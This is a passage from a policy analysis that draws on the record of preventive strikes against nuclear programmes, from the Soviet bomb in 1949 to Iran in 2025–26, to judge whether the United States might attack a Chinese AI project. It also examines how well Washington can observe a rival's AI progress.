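The United States responded by trying to stay ahead. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, after a debate that The New York Review of Books describes as secret and limited to a few people. That April, officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department completed *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret review of American strategy. It listed four possible policies: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of American and allied strength.

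In NSC 68, Nitze's team recommended a military build-up and rejected preventive war. They argued that an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They also wrote that the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviets into an agreement. They held this view despite warning that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack.

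### The advocates of preventive war

Some Americans did want to attack. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) found that most of them were in the armed forces. Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a senior adviser on the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, argued strongly for a preventive nuclear war in a classified memo. The board that evaluated those tests, led by the physicist Karl Compton, was more cautious. It reported in 1947 that the country must revise its idea of what counted as aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage.

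The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that Truman should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs and told him that the decision was political. Truman never made preventive war official policy.

General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, went further and publicly recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview. He had been the main author of an official study of the bombing of Japan, which argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy the United States. Destroying that force first would then count as defence. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that states could treat a bid for AI dominance as an act of war. After Anderson's interview, the Air Force chief of staff dismissed him from the college.

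Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, had made a similar argument shortly before, in a speech in Boston that August. He said the country should be willing to do anything for peace, including "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech, but Matthews kept his job until the following year, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

The idea also attracted civilians with very different politics. In *Nuclear monopoly*, the political scientist George Quester asked what had deterred the United States from attacking before 1949. Kenneth Blackwell's review of that book, titled *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, puts Bertrand Russell first in its list of the advocates Quester discusses. The list also includes Winston Churchill, Szilard, Groves and the mathematician John von Neumann. Russell, a philosopher later famous for opposing nuclear weapons,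 wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb. He would have carried out the threat, because he thought a one-sided nuclear war would be better than a general one later. He hoped the result would be a world government.

Preventive war therefore had serious supporters, some of them with access to the president. Officials considered the option and turned it down, which is better evidence about the US government than if nobody had proposed it.

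### Too few bombs, and too few targets

An attack in the first years of the monopoly would have been much weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests. The chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the military balance and the Berlin crisis of 1948, gives these figures for the American arsenal:

| Year | Nuclear warheads | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
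| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry atomic bombs, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach the Soviet Union. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack after he took over the bomber force in late 1948, and no crew hit its target.

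Planners also did not know where many of their targets were. Jacob Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) describes a list of about 4,000 Soviet industrial targets, many of which were out of date or impossible to locate. The Air Force tried to fill the gaps by interviewing soldiers who had fought against the Soviets in the war. In 1948 the head of the Navy doubted that bombers could get through Soviet air defences to targets "whose locations are not accurately known". Secret atomic sites would have been even harder to locate than ordinary factories.

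The most careful official assessment came in 1949, from a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive*, examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas, mostly with atomic bombs, in about 30 days. They expected the attack to:

- kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million
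- reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently
- leave the government in control and make most Soviet people more willing to fight
- leave the Soviet army able to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though fuel shortages would weaken it later.

These results assumed that every bomb would arrive and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. In LeMay's exercise that distance was 10,100 feet, so a real attack in 1949 would probably have done less damage than the committee predicted.

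Harmon and colleagues still called atomic weapons the only means of inflicting serious damage quickly. They were assessing a hypothetical war started by the Soviets, so they did not ask whether bombing could end the Soviet atomic project. But if ruining 70 cities would not have made Moscow surrender, the Soviets could have restarted the project, and the United States would have had to keep bombing or occupy the country. Quester likewise judged that a preventive war would have been far from a permanent solution.

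The shortage of weapons is a strong explanation for American restraint in 1946 and 1947, but a weaker one for 1949, when the stockpile had more than tripled in a year and new bombers could reach the Soviet Union from American bases. The shortage was also partly a choice. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion, and Truman held them to about half of that. A government determined to keep its monopoly by force could have bought more bombers, so the small force may have been as much a result of Truman's reluctance to attack as a cause of it.

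Fear of the Soviet Union could also be a reason to wait. NSC 68, written by Paul Nitze's team, described the Soviet Union as a mortal danger but recommended rearmament instead of an attack. Waiting would make an American threat more powerful, but it would also give the Soviets time to build weapons that made it too dangerous to carry out. A government that always expects to be better prepared next year may keep postponing action until the opportunity is gone.

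### Western Europe as a hostage

The Soviet Union could not strike American cities, but it could retaliate by invading countries friendly to the United States. It had about 175 army divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. In March 1949 British officials estimated that the West could muster only about ten divisions to meet an attack. According to a policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948, the Soviets could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months.

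As von Hippel wrote in American Scientist, officials realised that a strike on the Soviet atomic programme would start a major war. It would have been something like the Second World War, since American planners expected to retreat at first, bomb Soviet industry from distant bases, and then raise an army large enough to retake Europe.

The threat of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe is the most convincing of the military explanations because it applies to the whole period. Harmon and colleagues found that more bombs did not remove this threat. The Red Army could have marched west even after the most accurate raid. Some American estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but Western forces were still too weak to defend Europe.

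Soviet caution also made an attack easier to avoid. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of the American bomb. Stalin withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, dropped his demands on Turkey, and gave up his blockade of Berlin after Western aircraft flew supplies in. There is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought during the Berlin crisis, but their behaviour gave Truman few reasons to go to war. A rival that is vulnerable while it builds a weapon has good reason to avoid provoking its opponent until the weapon is ready.

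### Weariness and the first blow

Americans had just finished one world war and showed little desire to fight another. By 1947 the Air Force had shrunk from 230 groups to 55, only two of which were fully effective. Even during the Berlin crisis Truman resisted higher military spending, partly because he feared that rearmament would provoke the Soviets. The rapid demobilisation strongly suggests that voters and politicians wanted peace, but it is only indirect evidence of how they would have responded if a president had asked for an attack.

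Moral objections are harder to weigh. Truman wrote in his memoirs that it was foolish to think "that war can be stopped by war". Quester's thesis, as Blackwell summarises it, is that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Yet Truman's government had destroyed two Japanese cities. A 1947 war plan assigned 34 atomic bombs to 24 Soviet cities, and Truman said privately that he would use the bomb again if he had to. If moral objections restrained Truman, they were objections to starting a war and did not rule out killing civilians once it had begun.

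Gentile is right to distrust the memoirs, because Truman wrote them after deterrence had become accepted policy. The language that advocates of attacking first used in the 1940s is better evidence. They often avoided the words "preventive war" and described their proposals as defence. When Defense Secretary James Forrestal forwarded the Bikini board's proposal to the White House, he called an atomic strike before any Soviet attack "retaliation". People do not usually disguise a proposal unless they expect the plain version to cause offence, and Anderson's dismissal suggests that the advocates were right to expect it.

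### The belief that there was time

Until September 1949, Truman was told that the first Soviet bomb was probably years away, which would have made an early attack seem unnecessary. Anyone who accepted Groves's estimate could have left the problem to the next generation.

But the United States did not attack after the test either, when it had a large lead and could no longer expect a long monopoly. In April 1950 the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* predicted that the Soviets would have 100 bombs sometime in 1953 and 200, which might be enough to knock the United States out of a war, in mid-1954 at the earliest. The real danger was smaller, because the Soviets had only a handful of usable weapons at the end of 1951, according to Burr.

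Anderson and Matthews made their public arguments in this second period, and the government rejected them, so a mistaken forecast cannot be the whole explanation. Officials may have replaced it with a more accurate one, since even after losing the atomic monopoly they could still expect several years to pass before the Soviets could deliver a crippling attack. The point at which the danger would become unbearable was always in the future.

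### How much one case can prove

One decision not to attack does not show that the United States would never attack. Francis Gavin (2019) warns in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints policymakers who want lessons. In this case, the United States had several reasons not to attack. A strike would have worked badly and offended many Americans, and the United States might have lost its European allies. Any one of these reasons might have been enough, so we cannot tell from this case what would have happened if only one had been present.

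The Soviet bomb also posed a smaller threat than an AI takeover would, because it ended an American advantage without giving Moscow a decisive one. CIA analysts saw no apparent change in Soviet policy by April 1950, although other agencies disputed parts of their estimate. The analysts may have underestimated the bomb's effect, since Burr credits it with emboldening Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South that June. Still, the United States survived and could deter an attack on itself. A president who expected a rival's AI to make deterrence useless would have a much stronger reason to strike.

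Officials in the 1940s thought the stakes were high. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs wrote about preventing "military domination of the world by the USSR", and Nitze's team believed that the Kremlin wanted this domination. They still preferred, in the words of the National Security Council paper, to change the world "by means short of war". Fear of domination did not automatically lead the United States to attack, even when its rival had no nuclear weapons. That should lower confidence that such a fear would be enough to make a president attack China.

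### Which reasons would still apply

The United States is no longer short of weapons. It has thousands of nuclear warheads and can hit a building on another continent with conventional ones. Satellites have also solved part of the targeting problem, since a large data centre is far easier to find than a Soviet factory was in 1948.

Fear of retaliation is a greater obstacle to an attack now than it was in the Soviet case. Truman had to worry about losing Western Europe, while a president considering an attack on China would have to worry about Taiwan, American bases in Asia and American cities. If Truman's government would not risk a conventional war in Europe to prevent a Soviet bomb, a later one seems unlikely to readily risk a nuclear war to stop a data centre, unless it was convinced that letting the project continue would be far worse than a Soviet bomb had been.

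The moral objection to a preventive attack may be weaker now than it was in the 1940s. American presidents have since used force against weapons programmes in Iraq and Iran, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. War-weariness depends on a country's recent experience, so the public mood in 1946 is a poor guide to what it would be in 2026 or 2030.

Officials could easily come to believe again that they have time, settling on a comfortable number of years and repeating it. Gordin thinks AGI is harder to forecast than the Soviet bomb was, because the Americans of the 1940s were watching one country and already knew how to build the weapon. Forecasters now disagree about what AGI is, and companies keep much of the relevant information secret.

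A mistake about an adversary's progress might be harder to correct with AI. The United States was wrong about the date of the first Soviet test in 1949, but a single test did not give Stalin an arsenal, and Washington had years to respond. An AI could be ready for use as soon as its developers finished training it, and many copies could run at once on the computers that had trained it. If the AI were already able to take over, a government that discovered it only then might have little or no time to respond.

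## Which nuclear programmes were attacked, and what the attacks achieved

Truman's decision not to attack the Soviet atomic programme was typical. Since 1941, governments have attacked or seriously considered attacking nuclear sites in at least eleven countries, and outside wartime they have usually decided not to attack. But the United States did bomb Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026.

### The record since 1941

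*Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars. Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, then hit others in 1993 and 1998 during disputes over weapons inspections. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2012), counts only two strikes up to that date as peacetime attacks: Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

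Fuhrmann also describes governments that considered a strike but did not launch one: Egypt against Israel, India and Pakistan against each other, South Korea against North Korea, the Soviet Union against South Africa and China, and the United States against China, North Korea and Syria. That makes nine pairs of attacker and target, compared with two in which a peacetime strike followed. The Israeli and American attacks on Iran have since raised the number of pairs with a strike to four, so about three in ten of the known deliberations ended in an attack. The true share is probably lower, because a decision not to strike can stay secret for decades.

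*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) examines every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. Three conditions made a state more likely to attack or seriously consider it: an earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and clashing foreign policies. The results did not support the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States that felt threatened enough seemed willing to accept severe consequences.

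In the journal version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated the effect of past violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An effect nearly three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the original data and code, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that Fuhrmann and Kreps classified each case correctly. Correct classification matters a lot when there are so few attacks.

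The pair's companion study examined the results of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime raids modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The most successful raids came long before the target was close to building a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

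### China, 1963–64

John F. Kennedy's government considered attacking China's nuclear programme in more detail than is often recognised. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that the discussions included planning, although McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later described them as "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

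Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. According to the head of the US arms control agency, he wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Pentagon a list of ways to pressure Beijing, including sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion of the mainland from Taiwan, conventional air strikes and the use of a small nuclear weapon. But in the covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt military force "unrealistic". He warned of retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone, and thought Soviet help might persuade China to give in quickly.

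Kennedy's officials therefore tried to enlist the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China and stopped helping its bomb project. In May Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who refused to discuss it. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to ask whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Burr and Richelson think he could not have risked discussing an attack on another communist country.

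The Americans then turned to Taiwan. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In December, after Kennedy's assassination, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional air strikes. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

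American analysts were sure that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, so a raid there would not have destroyed a reactor. China was instead enriching uranium at Lanzhou. US officials had photographs of that plant, but thought it was too small to produce weapons-grade material when it was only months away from making enough for a bomb.

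The State Department official Robert Johnson then questioned whether an attack was necessary. In a study of October 1963, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory. He concluded that "present policies require no change", and the Secretary of State received the study well, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

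Bundy wasn't persuaded, and in 1964, now working for President Lyndon Johnson, he wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. But Johnson was running for election and wanted no confrontation, and the Soviet Union still would not help. China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. Senior officials kept discussing force for some months, but no longer thought it workable unless China first attacked a neighbour.

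The United States held back from attacking China's nuclear programme because acting without a partner looked likely to have serious drawbacks and because Robert Johnson's study had lowered the estimate of the harm a Chinese bomb would do. Fear of nuclear retaliation from Beijing cannot explain these decisions, since China had no nuclear weapons when Washington made them. The United States held back even though China met all three of Fuhrmann and Kreps's conditions and the two countries had fought in Korea only a decade earlier.

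### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. For years people cited the raid as proof that bombing works. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes this in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief. She found that Iraq wanted to gain experience at Osirak that would be useful if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without international inspections. It had not planned to make plutonium for bombs at Osirak itself. The raid turned a loosely organised effort into a determined secret one, and by 1991 Iraq was almost able to build a bomb.

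Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq never got a nuclear weapon. Amos Yadlin, a former Israeli intelligence chief, wrote that the Iraqi programme "never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this claim misleading at best, because it ignores what Iraq did in the decade after the raid. Still, as Fuhrmann and Kreps point out, France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, so the raid closed off Iraq's most convenient route to plutonium.

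Both sides can be partly right. Israel's raid destroyed Osirak, which Iraq could not easily replace, but afterwards Iraq's leaders wanted a bomb more and hid their work better. When the United States bombed Iraq ten years later, it missed some nuclear sites because it did not know about them. That war, which Saddam Hussein had started for other reasons, interrupted the secret programme. Without it, Iraq might have built a bomb, and people might now blame Israel's raid.

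Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that can already make its own nuclear fuel needs less time to rebuild, has more invested in the project, and has a new reason to want a deterrent.

### Two American refusals

In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea. International inspectors had found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants, and when they demanded special inspections, the country announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the US defense secretary, later said he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". This is some of the strongest evidence that the United States might accept great danger to stop a weapons programme.

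The risk was mostly to South Korea, because North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. Fuhrmann thinks the United States did not attack partly because of the expected military consequences. Diplomacy also offered an alternative. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for aid. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. We cannot tell from this case whether Perry would have gone ahead with an attack if the talks had failed.

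Syria in 2007 was a much easier target. Israel had discovered a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the US Air Force could destroy it, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor itself that September. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few governments complained.

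Bush may have found it easier to refuse because Israel could carry out the attack itself. Still, the US air force could also have done it, and the target country had no nuclear weapons. His refusal suggests that the United States sometimes holds back for political reasons even when the military risks are small.

### Iran, 2025–26

Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted in 2012 that Israel or the United States would bomb Iran, because a history of violence seemed almost a precondition for an attack and neither country had fought an open war with Iran. They also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the engineers to rebuild. The computer worm Stuxnet had already damaged Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without ending the programme.

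By 2025 one of these conditions had changed, because Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in 2024. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. These dates come from a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026).

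The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be active, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). Four months after the attacks, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, said that Iran had not resumed enrichment, according to Israel National News' *IAEA: Iran has not resumed enrichment* (2025).

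Most of the uranium seems to have survived. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent. This would need little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent usual in weapons, and would then be enough for about ten bombs. In *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* (2026), Grossi told the Associated Press that most of it was probably still at Isfahan. The agency thinks that tunnels there hold roughly 200 kilograms, which by the same estimate would be enough for at least four bombs.

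President Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Yet on 28 February 2026, eight months after those strikes ended, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and Trump said a major reason was to prevent it from getting a bomb. The second war had other aims too, including limiting Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supports. But if an attacker expects to have to strike again within a year, its first attack has done little more than delay the programme.

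In June 2026 Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum under which Iran would deal with its uranium stockpile, for instance by diluting it under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum dead three weeks later. By November the IAEA could inspect almost nothing in Iran except the power station at Bushehr. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) describes one enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it the day before the first Israeli attack, and inspectors still do not know exactly where it is.

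There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb in the 17 months since the first strikes, so the attacks have probably delayed any attempt, though nobody outside Iran can say by how much. The IAEA had no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons programme even before the attacks, so the delay depends partly on what Iran would otherwise have decided to do. Grossi warned in March that the fighting might convince some people in the Iranian government that they need a bomb. Iran had mastered enrichment long before 2025, so it is the kind of country where Braut-Hegghammer expected bombing to backfire.

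### Does the ability to retaliate explain the pattern?

The main cases suggest that attackers choose targets that cannot do them much harm:

| Programme | Decision | How the target could hit back |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States held back | Invade Western Europe |
| China, 1963–64 | United States held back | Widen the war in Asia |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel attacked | Few good options; no retaliation |
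| North Korea, 1994 | United States held back | Shell Seoul |
| Syria, 2007 | United States refused, Israel attacked | Few good options; no retaliation |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Israel and United States attacked | Missiles, allied militias, closing the Strait of Hormuz |

The United States and Israel attacked Iran knowing that it could hurt them. After the first Israeli attack, Iran retaliated massively but largely without result, according to the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*. Its targets included Israel's nuclear research centre at Dimona. In 2026 Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a danger that analysts had discussed for more than a decade.

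Fear of retaliation does not explain Syria well either. If it decided such cases, Bush should have agreed to Olmert's request. Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical finding is also evidence against that explanation, but their dataset combines attacks with cases in which a government only considered attacking. Fear of retaliation may do little to stop officials from drawing up plans and still stop a president from approving them, as it apparently did with North Korea. A study that treats planning and attacking as one outcome could easily miss that effect.

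A country able to hit back hard is often also large, with many nuclear sites far from its borders, so an attack on it is less likely to work. China in 1963 had all of these advantages. Six main cases are too few to separate fear of retaliation from doubts about whether bombing would work.

The evidence is clearer for countries that already have nuclear weapons, because no state has carried out a preventive attack on their nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union seriously contemplated a strike on Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test. The nearest exceptions came from states already under attack or at war. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear site in 1991 but missed, and Iran aimed at it in 2025. Nuclear weapons seem to have been enough to prevent anyone from starting a war by bombing a country's nuclear facilities, though they have not ruled out attacks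 once fighting has begun.

None of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons suffered a deliberate attack on its nuclear sites before it built its first bomb. Iraq, Syria and Iran did, and none of them is known to have built one. This could mean that bombing works, or that attackers picked programmes that were vulnerable and might have failed anyway. Iraq's history after 1981 shows that the second explanation is at least partly right.

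Iran is therefore not the most relevant precedent for an attack on a Chinese AI project, though it is the most recent. The United States was willing to bomb Iran, which could close a shipping lane, but that is weak evidence that it would bomb China, which could destroy American cities. Its reluctance to bomb nuclear-armed states may not extend to sabotage.

### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

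Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI has civilian uses almost everywhere and that civilian and military AI are often the same thing. A strike on a data centre might destroy a dangerous training run along with the computing that hospitals and banks rely on, and foreign governments would see the harm to hospitals and banks more easily than the loss of the training run. That makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. Israel bombed Osirak even though it was officially a civilian reactor and open to international inspectors.

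AI also has no equivalent of a first nuclear test. In 1964 American officials knew that they had to decide before China exploded a bomb, and after the explosion most of them lost interest in an attack. A president could always wait for the next AI model before deciding, which probably makes an attack less likely at any given moment. But there is also no obvious point at which a president would stop being tempted to attack. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous one, because governments may misjudge how far their rivals have got. If she is right, a president might attack a project that was never close to being able to take over.

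Governments ran all the nuclear programmes that Washington considered attacking, whereas companies build most frontier AI. A company needs customers, investors and imported equipment, so a foreign government can pressure it without bombing it. An American president might also find it hard to argue that a firm selling chatbots was part of an enemy's war effort. Private ownership therefore makes an open attack less likely in peacetime, but it offers little protection once a war has begun, as Iran's attacks on commercial data centres have shown.

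Speed is the one difference that could make an attack more likely. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. Fast progress in AI would bring that moment closer and leave less time for reassurance. It would also make an attack that caused only a short delay more useful, since six months might be a rival's entire lead. But the US government argued about China's bomb for more than three years and about Iran's enrichment for more than two decades. At that pace, it could still be debating when a rival finished. Speed therefore makes an attack more likely mainly if plans and legal opinions are ready beforehand.

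The stakes of AI are also more disputed. By 1963 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, yet Robert Johnson persuaded many officials that they could live with a Chinese one. Chinese AI would be easier to play down today because superintelligence is still hypothetical. This makes an attack less likely for now, but that could change quickly if an accident or a demonstration convinced Washington that the danger was real. Fuhrmann and Kreps found a strong sense of threat behind most attacks on nuclear programmes.

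## What Washington can know about a rival's progress

In the early 1960s American analysts mistook a Chinese fuel plant for a plutonium reactor. A Chinese AI project would be even harder to identify, because its buildings could look like those of any large online business and the dangerous part is software.

### Signs that outsiders can see

Data centres are the easiest sign to find. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they would be hard to move underground. Satellites can photograph such a site during construction, and its power supply limits the number of chips it can run. Analysts can also learn from chip sales, job advertisements and the movements of well-known researchers.

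Spending gives a rough idea of the scale of each country's AI effort. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, lists an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups and tens of billions of dollars in private investment. The figures cover different kinds of spending, but they leave little doubt that the United States is building more.

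Inputs like these are most useful for ruling projects out. Washington can worry less about a developer that has too few chips to train a frontier model by any known method. But a chip count is a poor guide to what the owner has achieved. RAND found that China allocates some of its chips inefficiently. Beijing is also building a national network to pool computing from public and private data centres, which might let a project draw on many ordinary sites rather than a single conspicuous one.

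Chinese labs also reveal a lot voluntarily. Several release models with open weights, which American testers can examine, and the labs describe their methods in papers. Kyle Chan described some of these methods in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026. DeepSeek, for example, found a more efficient way to perform attention, the step in which a model works out which parts of a text bear on each other, and Z.ai, another Chinese lab, adopted it. Moonshot AI developed a different method that sharply cuts the computing and memory needed for very long texts.

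### What stays hidden

Washington knows about these methods because the labs published them. A lab that kept a better one secret could get more out of the same chips, and its data centre would look the same from space. Stealing a model's weights would also leave little trace, since copying them requires no new building. And a company might keep a finished model on its own servers for months before any foreigner could test it.

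The hardest thing to judge is how much of a lab's research its own AI is doing. A lab whose AI ran most of its experiments might use no more electricity than before. It might hire fewer people, but companies cut back on hiring for many other reasons.

Washington might learn of a rival's progress through spying. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most labs "remarkably lax" and think that well-resourced states can get at their information. If that is true of Chinese labs, American intelligence could read researchers' messages or copy internal test results. But Washington can't count on keeping this access, because a lab that believed it had made a breakthrough would have a strong reason to tighten its security.

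*China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, concluded that the United States and its allies lacked the means to gather detailed enough information about Chinese work. The papers it examined date from 2018 to 2022, but the problem seems to persist. In August 2026 CNAS was still urging the government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

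Washington might not recognise a powerful Chinese AI even after somebody used it against an American target. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a roundup of the think tank's work on China, the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack relied on new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models are always months behind American ones on public tests of general ability. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also puts the gap at months, and adds that Chinese labs stay this close at a fraction of the cost. In 2025, RAND expected China to remain at least a close second.

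One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On that trend, a Chinese model seven points below the best American one would be six months behind. The index averages over many skills, so the same model could be nearly level in mathematics and much further behind in hacking.

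Testers can compare only the models they can use, and labs do not release a model on the day they finish it. The real lag depends on how long each side waits:

real lag = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese lab releases an equally good one in November. The lag between releases is eight months. If the Chinese lab finished its model in October, the real lag was nine months. If it finished in April and kept the model secret until November, the real lag was only three.

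Companies that compete for customers have good reason to release their best models quickly, so the public figures are probably a fair guide to their progress. The figures are least reliable for a secret state project, which might never release anything.

Public results can also make a lab look stronger than it is. CNAS believes that distilling American models has let Chinese developers make gains at a speed and scale they could not have reached otherwise. A lab that relies on copying may stay close to the leader without being able to overtake it. If Washington ignored this, it might wrongly expect China to pull ahead.

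Even if Washington knew the exact lag, it would know only who is ahead, and a project that is behind can still lose control of its AI. Daniel Remler of CNAS wants policymakers to stop thinking in terms of a race and measure the absolute risks of Chinese systems instead.

### Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI

Washington also has to judge what China's data centres are for. The CNAS report on AGI considered four interpretations of Beijing's aims and concluded that the best description might be a messy, still-developing mix of all four.

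People who think Beijing is serious about AGI often point to official plans. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* cites a ministry meeting in June 2025 and a government plan that August, which tied frontier models to industrial modernisation and set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. CSET's study of Chinese papers found that most were about routine applications, but enough dealt with possible precursors to AGI for CSET to consider China's stated ambition genuine. China's armed forces are also interested in AGI. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) appeared in the Chinese military's newspaper, though an article by two scholars at a defence university is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

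Sceptics think the Chinese government mostly wants to make the country richer. RAND found that discussion of AI in Beijing is less abstract than in Washington and focuses on economic and industrial uses. Brookings thinks Chinese AI companies are "playing a different game" from American ones, although they too are rushing to build world-class models.

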